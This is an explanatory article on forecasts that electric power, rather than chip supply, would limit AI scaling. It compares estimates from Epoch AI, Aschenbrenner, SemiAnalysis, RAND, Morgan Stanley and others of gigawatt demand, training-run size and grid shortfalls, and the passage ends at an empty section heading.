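# Predictions that electric power would become the binding limit on AI scaling, and how they fared

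## What it would mean for power to be the binding limit

AI runs on specialized chips, which need large amounts of electricity. From 2024 on, analysts, executives and researchers predicted that before the end of the decade electric power, rather than the supply of chips, would limit how much AI computing could run. The earliest date they gave was 2025, but most fell between 2027 and 2030, including the horizon of a 2024 forecast by the research group Epoch AI. In *Generative AI*, a late 2024 essay for the energy analysts BloombergNEF, Liebreich wrote that the industry had just realized the "rate-limiting factor" would be electrical power and no longer compute. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) had made a similar case that March in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, written for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells forecasts of chip and data center supply. Their subtitle, though, describes AI as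 "Limited By Datacenters Not Chips", and much of the later argument depends on the distinction between a shortage of data centers and a shortage of electricity.

Power is the binding limit on AI computing if adding more power would let more computing run and adding more of any other input would not. Data centers can use a great deal of electricity, push up bills and alarm grid planners even when the binding limit is something else, such as memory chips.

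### From chip to running computer

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computing, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Servers combine accelerators with ordinary processors, memory and network links, and data centers hold the servers in racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one common Nvidia rack holds 72 accelerators and uses more than 100 kilowatts in a cabinet a little over two meters tall, while racks in other data centers commonly use 10 kilowatts. Moving air cannot remove that much heat, so the building needs liquid cooling, with chillers or cooling towers outside. It also needs a substation, where transformers lower the voltage of power from the public grid or an on-site plant. Diesel generators usually provide backup during outages.

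At a site full of Nvidia's GB200 systems, the accelerators take only about 40% of the power needed at peak operation, by Epoch AI's estimates. For every 1,000 watts they draw, the rest of the server draws another 530. Switches and management machines raise the total to about 1,740 watts, and cooling and electrical losses raise it to about 2,440.

The links also take different amounts of time to build, which is where the worry about power starts. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that chip orders extend six months to two years ahead. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, takes around two years to build. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, estimates that a new gas-fired plant now takes at least four years, because turbines and large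 transformers alone take three to four years to arrive. If chip output grows quickly, power ordered on the old timetable arrives too late.

A simple model captures this:

accelerators running = the smaller of N and P ÷ p

N is the number of accelerators delivered, P is the power connected to finished buildings, and p is the power each accelerator needs, including its share of servers, cooling and losses.

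Suppose a hypothetical company's accelerators need 2 kilowatts each, all in, so one gigawatt can run 500,000 of them. In its first year, the company has 1 gigawatt connected and 400,000 accelerators. All of them run, and a fifth of the power goes unused. Chips are the binding limit, because the company could use another thousand chips immediately but would gain nothing from another 100 megawatts. In the second year, the supplier delivers 400,000 more accelerators, but the utility connects only another 0.2 gigawatts. The company now owns 800,000 accelerators and can run 600,000. Power has become the binding limit, because more chips would sit idle with the 200,000 already in the warehouse, while each extra 2 kilowatts would let the company run one more. The company's electricity use rose in the second year, but it would also have risen had chips stayed scarce, so rising use is no evidence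 about which limit binds.

The model counts chips, but newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. A company stuck at 1.2 gigawatts could therefore add computing by replacing old accelerators with new ones, so even a freeze on power would slow the growth of AI computing without stopping it. The phrase "only of it" in the definition is strictly true only for a given kind of chip. To compare mixed fleets, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides a site's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of one Nvidia H100, about 2 × 10^15 operations per second.

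The model leaves out financing, even though a company that cannot borrow will buy neither chips nor power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page lists an August 2026 case study of the AI developer Anthropic that found that financing was unlikely to be a bottleneck, but the study covers only one company.

### A gigawatt of what?

A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Forecasters use gigawatts for several different quantities, so two forecasts that seem to conflict may describe the same buildings.

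IT power is the rated power of the computing equipment alone, while facility power covers the whole site, including cooling and power losses. In December 2026 Epoch AI tracked 96 AI data centers with 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power. Both figures are maximums. Actual use averages 60–80% of capacity because machines sit idle or are shut down for maintenance. That would put average facility use across the 96 sites between 12 and 16 GW. Reports of 12, 15 or 20 GW for the same sites could therefore all be correct, depending on which measure is used.

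In 2024, Patel and colleagues estimated the power needs of a smaller cluster of 20,480 H100 chips. At 1,389 watts per chip, including servers and networking, the cluster needs 28.4 megawatts of IT power. They assumed that the equipment runs at 80% of its rating on average and that the building needs 1.25 times what the equipment uses. The site would therefore draw an average of 28.4 megawatts from the grid, which matches the IT figure only because 0.8 times 1.25 equals 1. At full load, it would need 35.6 megawatts.

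Utilities use another measure, interconnection capacity, which is the amount of power a data center requests at its point of connection to the grid. It includes margins for redundancy and maintenance, and Smith and colleagues estimate that sites use only about half of it. Their central forecast has all US data centers, AI and otherwise, consuming 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 74 GW over the year. If sites use half their interconnection capacity, that corresponds to 148 GW of connections. Comparing the 148 GW with another forecaster's average draw would suggest a doubling of demand that no one predicted.

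The average power use of AI servers is disputed. Smith and colleagues assume that servers answering users' requests will use 20% of their computing capacity in 2030, and that an idle server draws 20% of its rated power. On those assumptions, such a server averages at most 36% of its rated power, far below Epoch AI's 60–80%. They concede that verifiable data is lacking.

Epoch AI also estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. It multiplied chip sales by rated power and then by 2.5 to account for everything around the chip. This estimate does not contradict the data for the 96 sites, because it is a worldwide maximum that assumes every chip runs at full power at once, while the sites are only a sample. Epoch AI estimates that the sample holds 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%).

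### Three shortages under one name

Power could limit AI scaling if a region had too little generation to supply new data centers. To calculate the headroom for new load, grid planners take accredited capacity, the part of each plant's rated output that they count on when supply is tightest, and subtract the region's peak demand and the reserve it must hold. A shortage of this kind affects only a small number of hours. In Texas in 2024, for example, 42% of the grid's capacity went unused half the time. IFP, a US policy institute, was referring to generation when it called new power capacity the key technological barrier to building 5 GW computing clusters in the United States within five years.

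A region with spare power can still fail to deliver it to a particular site. Before a large data center or power plant connects, the grid operator simulates power flows at peak demand, works out which lines and substations would overload, and quotes the customer a price for the upgrades. If the customer agrees, the utility then has to build the upgrades. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the whole problem lies at this stage and that the country is not short of energy. Ontiveros and colleagues describe a typical case in which a utility promises 500 megawatts for 2027 and later moves the date to 2029 because it cannot get transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner.

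IFP and Works in Progress disagree less than they appear to, because slow grid connections lead to a shortage of generation a few years later. Power plants also have to wait for a connection, and their median wait grew from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

The remaining kind of shortage is of powered shells, which are finished buildings with electricity connected. Servers cannot run without one, even if the region has generation and the utility has built the line. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, complained in late 2025 of having chips in stock but no "warm shells to plug into". Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) and TechRadar both reported this as a shortage of power. Nadella's own wording was looser and included the difficulty of finishing construction fast enough at places close to power, so a construction delay alone would have led to the same complaint.

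Each shortage has a different remedy. A distant new power station doesn't help a site that lacks a transformer. Generators at the site, called behind-the-meter power because the electricity never passes through the public grid, get around the first two shortages but don't help if the hall is unfinished. A shortage at one site also need not limit the total power available for training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10 GW training run that uses spare capacity at 23 existing gas plants, linked by 4,800 km of optical fiber.

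### A cap, a delay or a higher price

Power could hold AI back through a cap or a delay, and the consequences would be very different. Under a cap, buyers cannot get more power by a given date at any price, and growth flattens. A delay is milder, though the shortfall on a single date can look just as bad. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that the power requirements of data centers have roughly doubled each year. Suppose that planned capacity also doubles each year and every site opens one year late. On any date, running capacity is half of what was planned, but it still doubles annually. Growth slows only if the delay keeps getting longer. If the delay lengthens by three months each year, growth falls from 100% a year to about 68%.

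The third possibility is that power arrives on time but costs more. Ostrovsky expects something like this, because energy is cheap next to hardware and operators who can afford chips can probably afford power. Published estimates support the claim about relative cost. Epoch AI puts the cost of a data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) puts the cost of a dedicated power plant for a gigawatt of IT power at about $5 billion. A buyer who paid double to get the plant sooner would spend an extra $5 billion, about an eighth of the cost of the data center.

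Holbrook and colleagues argue that a gigawatt of power can bring in $100 billion a year from selling access to AI models, enough to repay the cost of the power plant in about 20 days. The revenue figure deserves some caution because it comes from modeling by SemiAnalysis, which sells energy research to the industry. But the argument would hold even at a tenth of that revenue, since sales would still cover the plant's cost in about six months.

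The second half of Ostrovsky's argument is weaker. A rich buyer can outbid a poorer one for a transformer, but this does not increase the total number of transformers. A high price removes a cap only if someone can make more equipment or find a substitute before the forecast date.

### How to tell which limit binds

The most direct test is which resource sits idle. Chips waiting for power suggest that power is the limit, while powered buildings waiting for chips, as in the shortage of 2026, suggest that chips are. A small stock of uninstalled chips is weak evidence, since Epoch AI assumes that a quarter of a year normally passes between sale and installation. One company's unused chips also don't show that power limits the whole industry, because another company may have powered space with no chips to fill it.

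Public data is weak on whether chips are sitting idle. Epoch AI's total from chip sales assumes that every chip is plugged in. For most sites, Epoch estimates IT power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then infers the number of chips by assuming that every hall is full. Comparing the two totals might in principle reveal idle chips, but it is far too uncertain how much of the world the sites cover. The test therefore relies on statements from companies, which have their reasons for blaming one supplier or another.

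The premium buyers pay to get power sooner is harder to fake. Extra power was worth nothing to the invented company in its first year, but in its second it was worth whatever 200,000 accelerators without power could earn. A large premium for early power is therefore good evidence of scarcity, but buyers sign for power years ahead, so a premium paid in 2026 may reflect a shortage they expect in 2028.

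The last test is whether growth fell below the forecast, and the result depends on what the forecaster counted. In *AI data center energy in 2026*, Mytton separates models based on equipment shipments from models based on announced projects. Models based on announcements show where developers want power, but Mytton warns that an announcement is a claim on land, equipment and grid connections, not consumption. If growth falls short of the announcements, it may only mean that developers announced too much.

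Demand can also fall short of forecasts for reasons unrelated to supply. In 1999, as Liebreich recounts, Peter Huber and Mark Mills thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would take half of the US grid within a decade. In 2011 data centers were still using less than 2% of the country's power, because companies had moved to more efficient machines and buildings, not because electricity had run out. A shortfall in AI computing by 2027 or 2030 would support the prediction only if chips were sitting unused for lack of power at the time, or buyers were paying heavily to get power sooner.

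## Forecasts built from the growth of training runs

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. Researchers measure its size in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. By 2024, the largest runs were growing about fourfold a year. Several forecasters extended that trend to 2030 and estimated how much power a single run would then need. Their estimates ranged from 4 GW to 100 GW, mostly because they disagreed about how efficient chips would become and how long runs would last.

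### Six gigawatts for one run

The most detailed calculation is in Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from August 2024. It starts with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained on 16,000 H100 chips and released the month before. Epoch AI allowed 1,700 watts per chip, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. Patel and colleagues had calculated nearly the same wattage per chip for a similar cluster at full load. The run took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. At fourfold annual growth, the largest run of 2030 would take 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 5,000 times as much.

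Power would grow far less than that. The arithmetic that chips could do per watt had improved by 28% a year since 2010, which comes to a factor of about four by the end of the decade. Developers were also starting to train with 8-bit numbers in place of 16-bit ones, and a chip can do roughly twice as many of these less precise operations for the same power. Finally, runs were getting 20% longer each year. At that rate Llama's 72 days would become about 216 by 2030, and a cluster a third of the size could do the same work. Multiplied together, the savings come to a factor of 24:

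27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 GW

Modest changes to the inputs change this estimate greatly. If runs stopped getting longer, the same run would need 17 GW. If training compute grew threefold a year instead of fourfold, the largest run of 2030 would need only about 1 GW, so the growth rate is the most important assumption. Fourfold growth looks less secure than it did in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since then. At that rate, training compute can keep growing fourfold a year only if runs get longer or use a larger share of the world's chips every year.

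Epoch AI then estimated how much power one developer could get. For a single campus, it looked at what companies were already planning, from Amazon's 960-megawatt contract with a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to the 5 GW site that OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly considering. It also estimated the power available for a run spread across many sites. US data centers had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024, and growth of 15% a year would bring that to 90 GW by 2030. Websites, ordinary cloud computing and other non-AI uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The leading company might hold a third of the AI capacity and give 80% of its share to one run, or about 8 GW.

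The 30 GW is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers. If total capacity grew by 10% a year, only 11 GW would be left for AI and about 3 GW for the run. At 20%, the run could have 15 GW. The 80% share also looks generous, since Epoch AI wrote a year later that AI power was split about equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users). An equal split would leave the leading company about 3 GW for training in 2030, but because the company chose to use the rest for other work, not because of a power shortage.

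For chips, Epoch AI expected the tightest points to be high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an accelerator, and the packaging step that joins the two. It projected that output would grow by 30% to 100% a year. The resulting estimates for 2030 were:

| Limit | Available to one developer | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
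| Power across a US network of sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |

Epoch AI concluded that power would probably limit training runs first and chips second, but its ranges give that order little support. The estimates for power across a network of sites and for chips overlap from 10^29 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP, and the run that the trend predicts for 2030 falls inside both. The central estimates differ by about a factor of three, while the power range alone spans a factor of a hundred. By the arithmetic above, 8 GW would allow a run of roughly 3 × 10^29 FLOP, and the central chip estimate would allow 9 × 10^29.

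The order also depends on how Epoch AI treated new power plants. It assumed nobody would build more than utilities and analysts already forecast, and called this conservative. Yet it also thought a developer could afford to build much more, because power would cost about 40% as much as the chips in 2030 even if AI companies paid for all the new gas plants themselves. Epoch AI thought suppliers could add 100 GW with three to five years' notice, and described power as "more malleable" than chip production, which a few companies control. Its doubts were about the grid, where connections involve long waits and transmission lines take about ten years to build.

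A year later, Berg and Ho (2025) took the argument further in Epoch AI's newsletter. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, they imagined the US government pooling the country's AI chips for a single run by the end of 2027. They estimated that the project could gather 27 million H100-equivalents, which would need 7.4 GW, and that power would not be a bottleneck compared with chips. Developers were already planning 8.8 GW of new gas plants for 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to give its project priority. One favored buyer could therefore get enough power, but less would be left for everyone else.

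The main finding of the 2024 report was that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be possible by 2030, so training could keep growing fourfold a year for the rest of the decade. Citing the report as a prediction that power will stop AI scaling before 2030 misstates its conclusion. The finding would be wrong if a developer with the money and chips for such a run could not get the electricity by the end of 2030. If developers run out of chips while they still have power to spare, then the claim that power will be the first limit is wrong. The finding will remain untested if no one tries to train a model that large.

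Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that bigger sites take longer to build, which could also slow growth even if power is ready when they open. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, finished its Colossus cluster in 122 days, but Meta's Hyperion site, at over 1.5 GW, will take four to five years.

### The same run at 100 gigawatts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a far larger forecast of power demand two months before Epoch AI. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, projects that the power demand of the largest training cluster will grow tenfold every two years, from 1 GW around 2026 to 10 GW around 2028 and 100 GW around 2030. The 2030 cluster would cost over a trillion dollars and use the equivalent of more than 20% of current US electricity production.

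Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI both expected the largest training run of 2030 to use about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, the OpenAI model from 2023. Their power estimates differ because they converted compute into power differently. Aschenbrenner used 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent for every year to 2030, less than the 1,400 watts he cited for a real H100. Epoch AI assumed a 24-fold power saving, without which its estimate would have been 136 GW.

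The constant kilowatt is therefore the most important assumption, and it is hard to reconcile with how chips have improved. Aschenbrenner thought the remaining gains in efficiency were limited, and he expected that if a breakthrough did come, developers would use just as much power to train something bigger. That makes the 100 GW a guess about how much electricity developers will want to buy, which can be right even if a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4 turns out to need 6 GW.

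Aschenbrenner wrote that power had already become "the binding constraint" on the clusters planned for 2026 and especially 2028. The grid had little spare capacity, long-term contracts already committed much of the supply, and US generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade. He thought chips would be easier to supply because AI accelerators probably took up less than 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, so it could shift capacity from other products. But he also expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to be the main limits on making more accelerators in the near term. These claims about power and chips can both be true only if they apply at different scales, as when a developer can't find 10 GW in one place while the industry as a whole is short of chips.

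Aschenbrenner was optimistic that natural gas could supply the power. He estimated that a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in less than a year, and that the power plants would cost about $100 billion, a tenth of the cost of the cluster. He saw permitting rules and climate commitments as the obstacles, and wrote that the constraint "can, must, and will be solved". He expected building enough turbines to be the harder part, but thought a large gas plant would take about two years. By 2026, Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that one would take four years or more.

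Aschenbrenner's forecast is easier to check than most because it gives dates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site at about 1,037 megawatts of IT power in November 2026, so the first gigawatt came on time, though a site that size may be used for much besides training one model. The 10 GW cluster due around 2028 will be a much harder test. If it is built on time, he was right that the United States could solve the problem. If it is late, his claim about power holds only if developers had the chips and money but lacked the electricity.

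Money may well run short before power does. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* expects training systems to reach only 2 GW in 2028, whereas the trend from 2022 to 2026 would give 5 GW. The commenter estimates that a 5 GW system would cost at least $50 billion a year for training alone, and about twice that with inference, which takes half the budget.

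### Counting every chip instead of one run

On June 20, 2024, a user called Lao Mein posted *Actually, Power Plants May Be an AI Training Bottleneck* on the online forum LessWrong. Lao Mein calculated that if US data centers added an average of 5 million H100 chips a year from 2024 to 2026, they would have 15 million by the end of 2026. At 2 kilowatts each, the chips would need 30 GW, or 6% of the 500 GW that US power plants were producing on average. A gas plant takes two to three years to build, so construction would have had to start in January 2024 on six times as much capacity as the country planned to bring online in 2025.

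These forecasts assume that every new chip needs new generating capacity. Lao Mein reasoned that AI chips are so expensive, and lose value so fast, that their owners will run them at all hours, including the few when the grid has no spare power.

Commenters challenged that assumption. One pointed out that 500 GW was average output, while US plants could produce over 1,000 GW, with much of that capacity idle except at peak times. A data center willing to shut down at those times could run on existing plants, although some were old or legally limited in how many hours they could run. Another commenter thought that hospitals and other owners of backup generators would switch them on at peak times if the price were high enough, so the chips could keep running.

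In the same thread, Lao Mein estimated the cost of leaving chips idle. A $40,000 chip might lose $8,000 of its value in a year, so leaving it off 10% of the time would waste $800. That is a good argument against relying on solar power alone, the suggestion under discussion, but a poor one against shutting down for rare peaks in demand. Epoch AI cites a 2025 estimate by Norris and colleagues that the US grid could take another 76 GW of data centers if those data centers cut back for 22 hours a year. At Lao Mein's rate of depreciation, 22 hours off would cost about $20 per chip.

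Other replies were about what companies would do if power became scarce. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity for an H100 costs about $1,800, roughly 6% of the chip's price, so data centers could easily outbid other customers. Developers could also work harder on training methods that need less compute. Lao Mein eventually conceded most of the point, writing "I don't think there will actually be an electricity shortage" and predicting that lobbying would get gas plants built faster than the post had assumed.

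The original prediction will be wrong if, by the end of 2026, accelerators equivalent to about 15 million H100s are running in the United States without a national shortage of power generation. Its demand figure was at least the right order of magnitude, given Epoch AI's estimate that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW.

### Four to sixteen gigawatts

Epoch AI returned to the question in August 2025, this time with EPRI, a research institute that electric utilities fund. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) uses a simple formula:

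annual growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

Compute had been growing fourfold a year, run length 26% and efficiency 40%, which implies that power grew about 2.3-fold a year, close to the measured 2.2-fold. For the years to 2030, the forecasters assumed that compute would grow 4.2-fold a year, efficiency 33% to 52%, and run length only 10% to 20%. Sampling from these ranges, they projected that power would grow 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold a year. They expected the largest run's power needs to rise from about 100 MW in early 2025 to 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

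This forecast is mostly above the historical trend because of its assumption about run length. Many large training runs already lasted about 100 days, and at 26% growth a year they would last 400 days within six years. Few developers would wait that long, because a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and finish at the same time. If runs can't get longer, they need bigger clusters, and so more power, to reach the same total compute. With the other inputs at their middle values, a run in 2030 would need about 14 GW if run length grows by 10% a year, or about 7 GW if it grows by 26%.

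Developers might also accept slower growth instead of buying bigger clusters, as the white paper acknowledges. Epoch AI has since estimated that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that total growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. If clusters kept growing at their historical rate, the largest run in 2030 would be near the bottom of the range.

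EPRI and Epoch AI forecast demand but did not model supply in detail. They wrote that it was unclear whether a 10 GW run would be feasible by 2030, even across several sites, and that growth at the high end was less likely to be achievable. They also saw some evidence in companies' building plans that power was not yet limiting the size of training runs. The paper therefore cannot support a claim that power will be the binding limit, although its figure of 16 GW for one run could easily be mistaken for such support.

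The forecast fails if the largest run of 2030 draws less than 4 GW or more than 16 GW. A figure below 4 GW would not by itself be evidence of a power shortage, since developers might have run out of money, chips or reasons to scale. The figure may also be hard to find out. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, as the largest known run. A chart by Poleg in *Frontier training power draw* shows a record of just over 100 MW in August 2026, when even the slowest growth in the forecast would have brought it to about 350 MW. Growth so far looks slower than forecast, but the chart relies on what developers disclose and would omit a larger run that nobody has described.

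### Spreading a run across several sites

Sixteen gigawatts is three times what Epoch AI thought one campus could supply by 2030. A developer who wanted that much would have to divide the work among data centers in different places. The simplest way is to give each site a full copy of the model. Each site processes its own part of a batch of training data and calculates how the model should change. The sites then exchange their results over optical fiber and combine them, so that all the copies are identical when the next batch begins.

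Chips in a training run spread across distant sites could sit idle while waiting for data from one another. In its 2024 report, Epoch AI considered an 11,000 km loop of fiber around the United States. Distance alone would add 110 milliseconds to each exchange, which would still allow 240 million exchanges in a 300-day run, enough for about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. The amount of data is a tighter limit. With a single network switch of the kind available in 2024, each exchange would take about five seconds, and the largest possible run would be only 3 × 10^28 FLOP. However, developers can use many switches in parallel, and Epoch AI expected that by 2030 the links would allow runs at least ten times as large.

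In October 2025 Epoch AI examined the 10 GW design with 23 gas plants in more detail. Its hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each batch takes about 4.8 seconds to process, and the sites then take about 220 milliseconds to exchange data over links with 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Even if the chips sat idle during the exchanges, a 100-day run would take only about five days longer. The network would cost $410 million, compared with $90 billion to build the data centers. Epoch AI concluded that finding power was "unlikely to significantly slow AI scaling".

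Companies have some practical experience with training a model across separate sites. A commenter on Lao Mein's post worried that a future model would need 6 GW at a single campus, and could not tell whether Google had trained its Gemini models at separate locations or just in neighboring buildings. Google's Jeff Dean later said that the company had used data centers in several metropolitan areas, but he did not say how far apart they were. Nvidia has tested this on a smaller scale, training a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

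Companies still prefer one large campus when they can get it. A network has more parts that can fail, the fiber needs permits in every state it crosses, and a future training method might need more communication than long-distance links can carry. EPRI and Epoch AI suggested another reason, that companies had not yet used up the sites with good grid connections. If so, the plans for giant campuses suggest that local power was not yet a hard limit in 2025.

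Splitting a run helps most when the problem is getting several gigawatts to one place. Utilities are more willing to take on smaller customers, and requests for smaller connections tend to go through faster. But each of the 23 sites would still need its own substation and transformers, and Epoch AI doubted that those plants would have that much capacity to spare. Splitting a run also doesn't increase the total supply of electricity, so it wouldn't help if the whole country ran short.

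## Forecasts of a national shortage of power

Several forecasters expected a national power shortage. They estimated how much power data centers would need by a given year, subtracted what they thought utilities and developers could supply, and called the difference a shortfall. The best-known figures come from the investment bank Morgan Stanley. Its highest estimate, from February 2026, was that US data centers would be 49 GW short by 2028.

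### How the subtraction works

By the summer of 2026 the bank had lowered its estimate to 38 GW. The Motley Fool (2026), an investment site, lists the parts. US data centers would need about 68 GW of new power between 2026 and 2028. Projects already under construction would cover 15 GW, and the grid could supply another 15 GW:

68 − 15 − 15 = 38 GW

If demand turns out 10% lower, the shortfall drops 18%, to 31 GW. If supply is also 10% higher, the shortfall drops to 28 GW, about a quarter below the original figure.

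A change in demand alters the gap by a much larger proportion when the gap is small. Waggs (2026), in *Can the grid deliver the watts the chips have already ordered?*, a newsletter issue based on the bank's June workbook, reports that gas turbines, fuel cells, sites at nuclear plants and converted bitcoin mines would still leave the country about 11 GW short. A 10% fall in demand would cut that gap to 4 GW, and a 10% rise would widen it to 18 GW.

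Nobody can forecast demand to within 10%. According to Reuters' *US data-center power use could nearly triple by 2028, DOE-backed report says* (2024), Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expected US data centers to need between 74 and 132 GW in 2028. That 58 GW spread is larger than any shortfall Morgan Stanley has calculated.

A shortfall will never show up directly in electricity data, because consumption can't exceed supply. The evidence will again have to come from idle chips and from how much buyers pay to get power sooner.

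### Chips against buildings

In March 2024, Patel and colleagues made a similar comparison, but with the supply of data centers instead of electricity. They compared the power that the chips on order would need with the capacity of more than 3,500 North American data centers, which they were tracking partly by satellite. On the demand side, for example, Wall Street expected Nvidia to ship at least 3 million accelerators that year, which would need about 4.2 GW.

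SemiAnalysis forecast that the world's data centers would need 96 GW of IT power by 2026, up from 49 GW in 2023, and that AI would use about 40 GW of it. It also forecast that US capacity would have to triple between 2023 and 2027. The AI forecast was reasonable, given Epoch AI's estimate that the AI chips sold through 2025 need about 30 GW.

Patel and colleagues warned of "a real power crunch coming soon", but they described obstacles inside data centers in the most detail. Most leased data centers could supply only about 12 kilowatts to each rack, and a single server with eight H100 chips needed 10. Meta had halted work on planned data centers to redesign them for AI. Patel and colleagues also thought the United States could respond flexibly because it had cheap and secure fuel, and expected Europe to struggle. Their article therefore only weakly supports the claim that the United States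 would run out of electricity.

### Demand on a growth curve

The largest of these demand forecasts, *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), was published in early 2025 by RAND, a US research institute. It extrapolates the growth of AI chip production and puts the needs of AI data centers at 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, makes clear that these figures are worldwide. Readers of RAND's summary could easily take them for US figures because it goes straight on to American construction problems.

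RAND's forecast that AI's power demand would rise from 68 GW in 2027 to 327 GW in 2030 implies growth of nearly 70% a year. At 50% a year, demand would reach 230 GW in 2030. By June 2026, the research and advisory firm Gartner expected all the world's data centers to need 290 GW in 2030, less than RAND had forecast for AI alone.

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025) estimated that the US AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028. The estimate drew partly on forecasts from SemiAnalysis, which had projected 56 GW of IT power for AI in the United States that year, and RAND, which had projected 117 GW worldwide, of which the US share would be a little under half. In its own calculation, Anthropic expected a single training run to need a 5 GW data center in 2028. A handful of competing companies would therefore need 20 to 25 GW for training, and inference would need at least as much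 again.

Anthropic's estimate of 5 GW per training run looks high. A month later, EPRI and Epoch AI forecast 1 to 2 GW for the largest run of 2028. At 2 GW per run, Anthropic's method gives only about 20 GW in total. Epoch AI also considered more than 50 GW of US AI capacity plausible, but by 2030.

Anthropic wrote that infrastructure constraints "may start significantly limiting domestic AI operations" by 2028. It meant this as a warning rather than a prediction of failure, since it also thought the country had "ample options" for building in time. The company buys a huge amount of computing power and would benefit from the faster permits and grid connections it requested.

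Forecasts of AI's power demand grew very quickly between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic cites a 2023 estimate from the equipment maker Schneider Electric that AI would need 14 to 19 GW worldwide in 2028. RAND's 2025 estimate for 2028 was at least six times as high.

### How much power is spare?

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from a Washington think tank, makes the strongest claim. CSIS wrote that electricity supply was already "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Its best evidence is that developers accepted higher costs to get power early. Data centers in Northern Virginia faced waits of up to seven years, and in Memphis xAI rented mobile gas generators that cost far more to run than a large power plant. CSIS also wrote that hyperscalers could not power the chips they already owned. This would nearly prove the claim,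 but CSIS did not name any companies or say how many chips were idle.

These examples show scarcity in particular places. For the country as a whole, CSIS relied on accredited capacity, the output that grid planners count on at peak times. The rated output of US power plants had grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW, but accredited capacity had stayed flat or even fallen as wind and solar replaced coal. PJM, the largest US grid operator, counts on 84% of a coal plant's rating at peak times, against 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. CSIS concluded that the nation had effectively no spare capacity, and that every new gigawatt of data centers needed a new gigawatt of accredited generation nearby.

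That conclusion holds only if data centers never reduce their power use at peak times. Norris and colleagues estimate that cutting back for less than a day a year would make room for many more data centers.

CSIS's demand forecast also has problems. CSIS used SemiAnalysis's figure of just over 80 GW of data centers that could open in the United States by 2030, and estimated that they could use more than 800 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. But 80 GW running around the clock uses only 701 TWh a year. The higher estimate is possible only if the 80 GW excludes cooling and the computers run at nearly full power all year.

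RAND's estimates show how uncertain the future supply of power is. RAND (2025) warned in September that AI's needs might exceed the net capacity available on the US grid by 2030. Many planned power plants never open, and RAND calculated that each extra percentage point of projects completed would add 5 GW. Five more points would bring the total to about 58 GW, from an implied baseline of about 32 GW.

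TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) reports that by August 2026 RAND was estimating 82 GW of net new capacity by 2030, with 33 GW from the grid and 49 GW from behind-the-meter plants. The grid figure had barely changed in a year, so nearly all the increase in the estimate came from on-site generators. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates that reforms to permits, grid connections and backup generation could add another 92 to 297 GW. Depending on how much of that capacity is added, the same demand forecast can imply a severe shortage or a comfortable surplus.

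### Morgan Stanley's moving total

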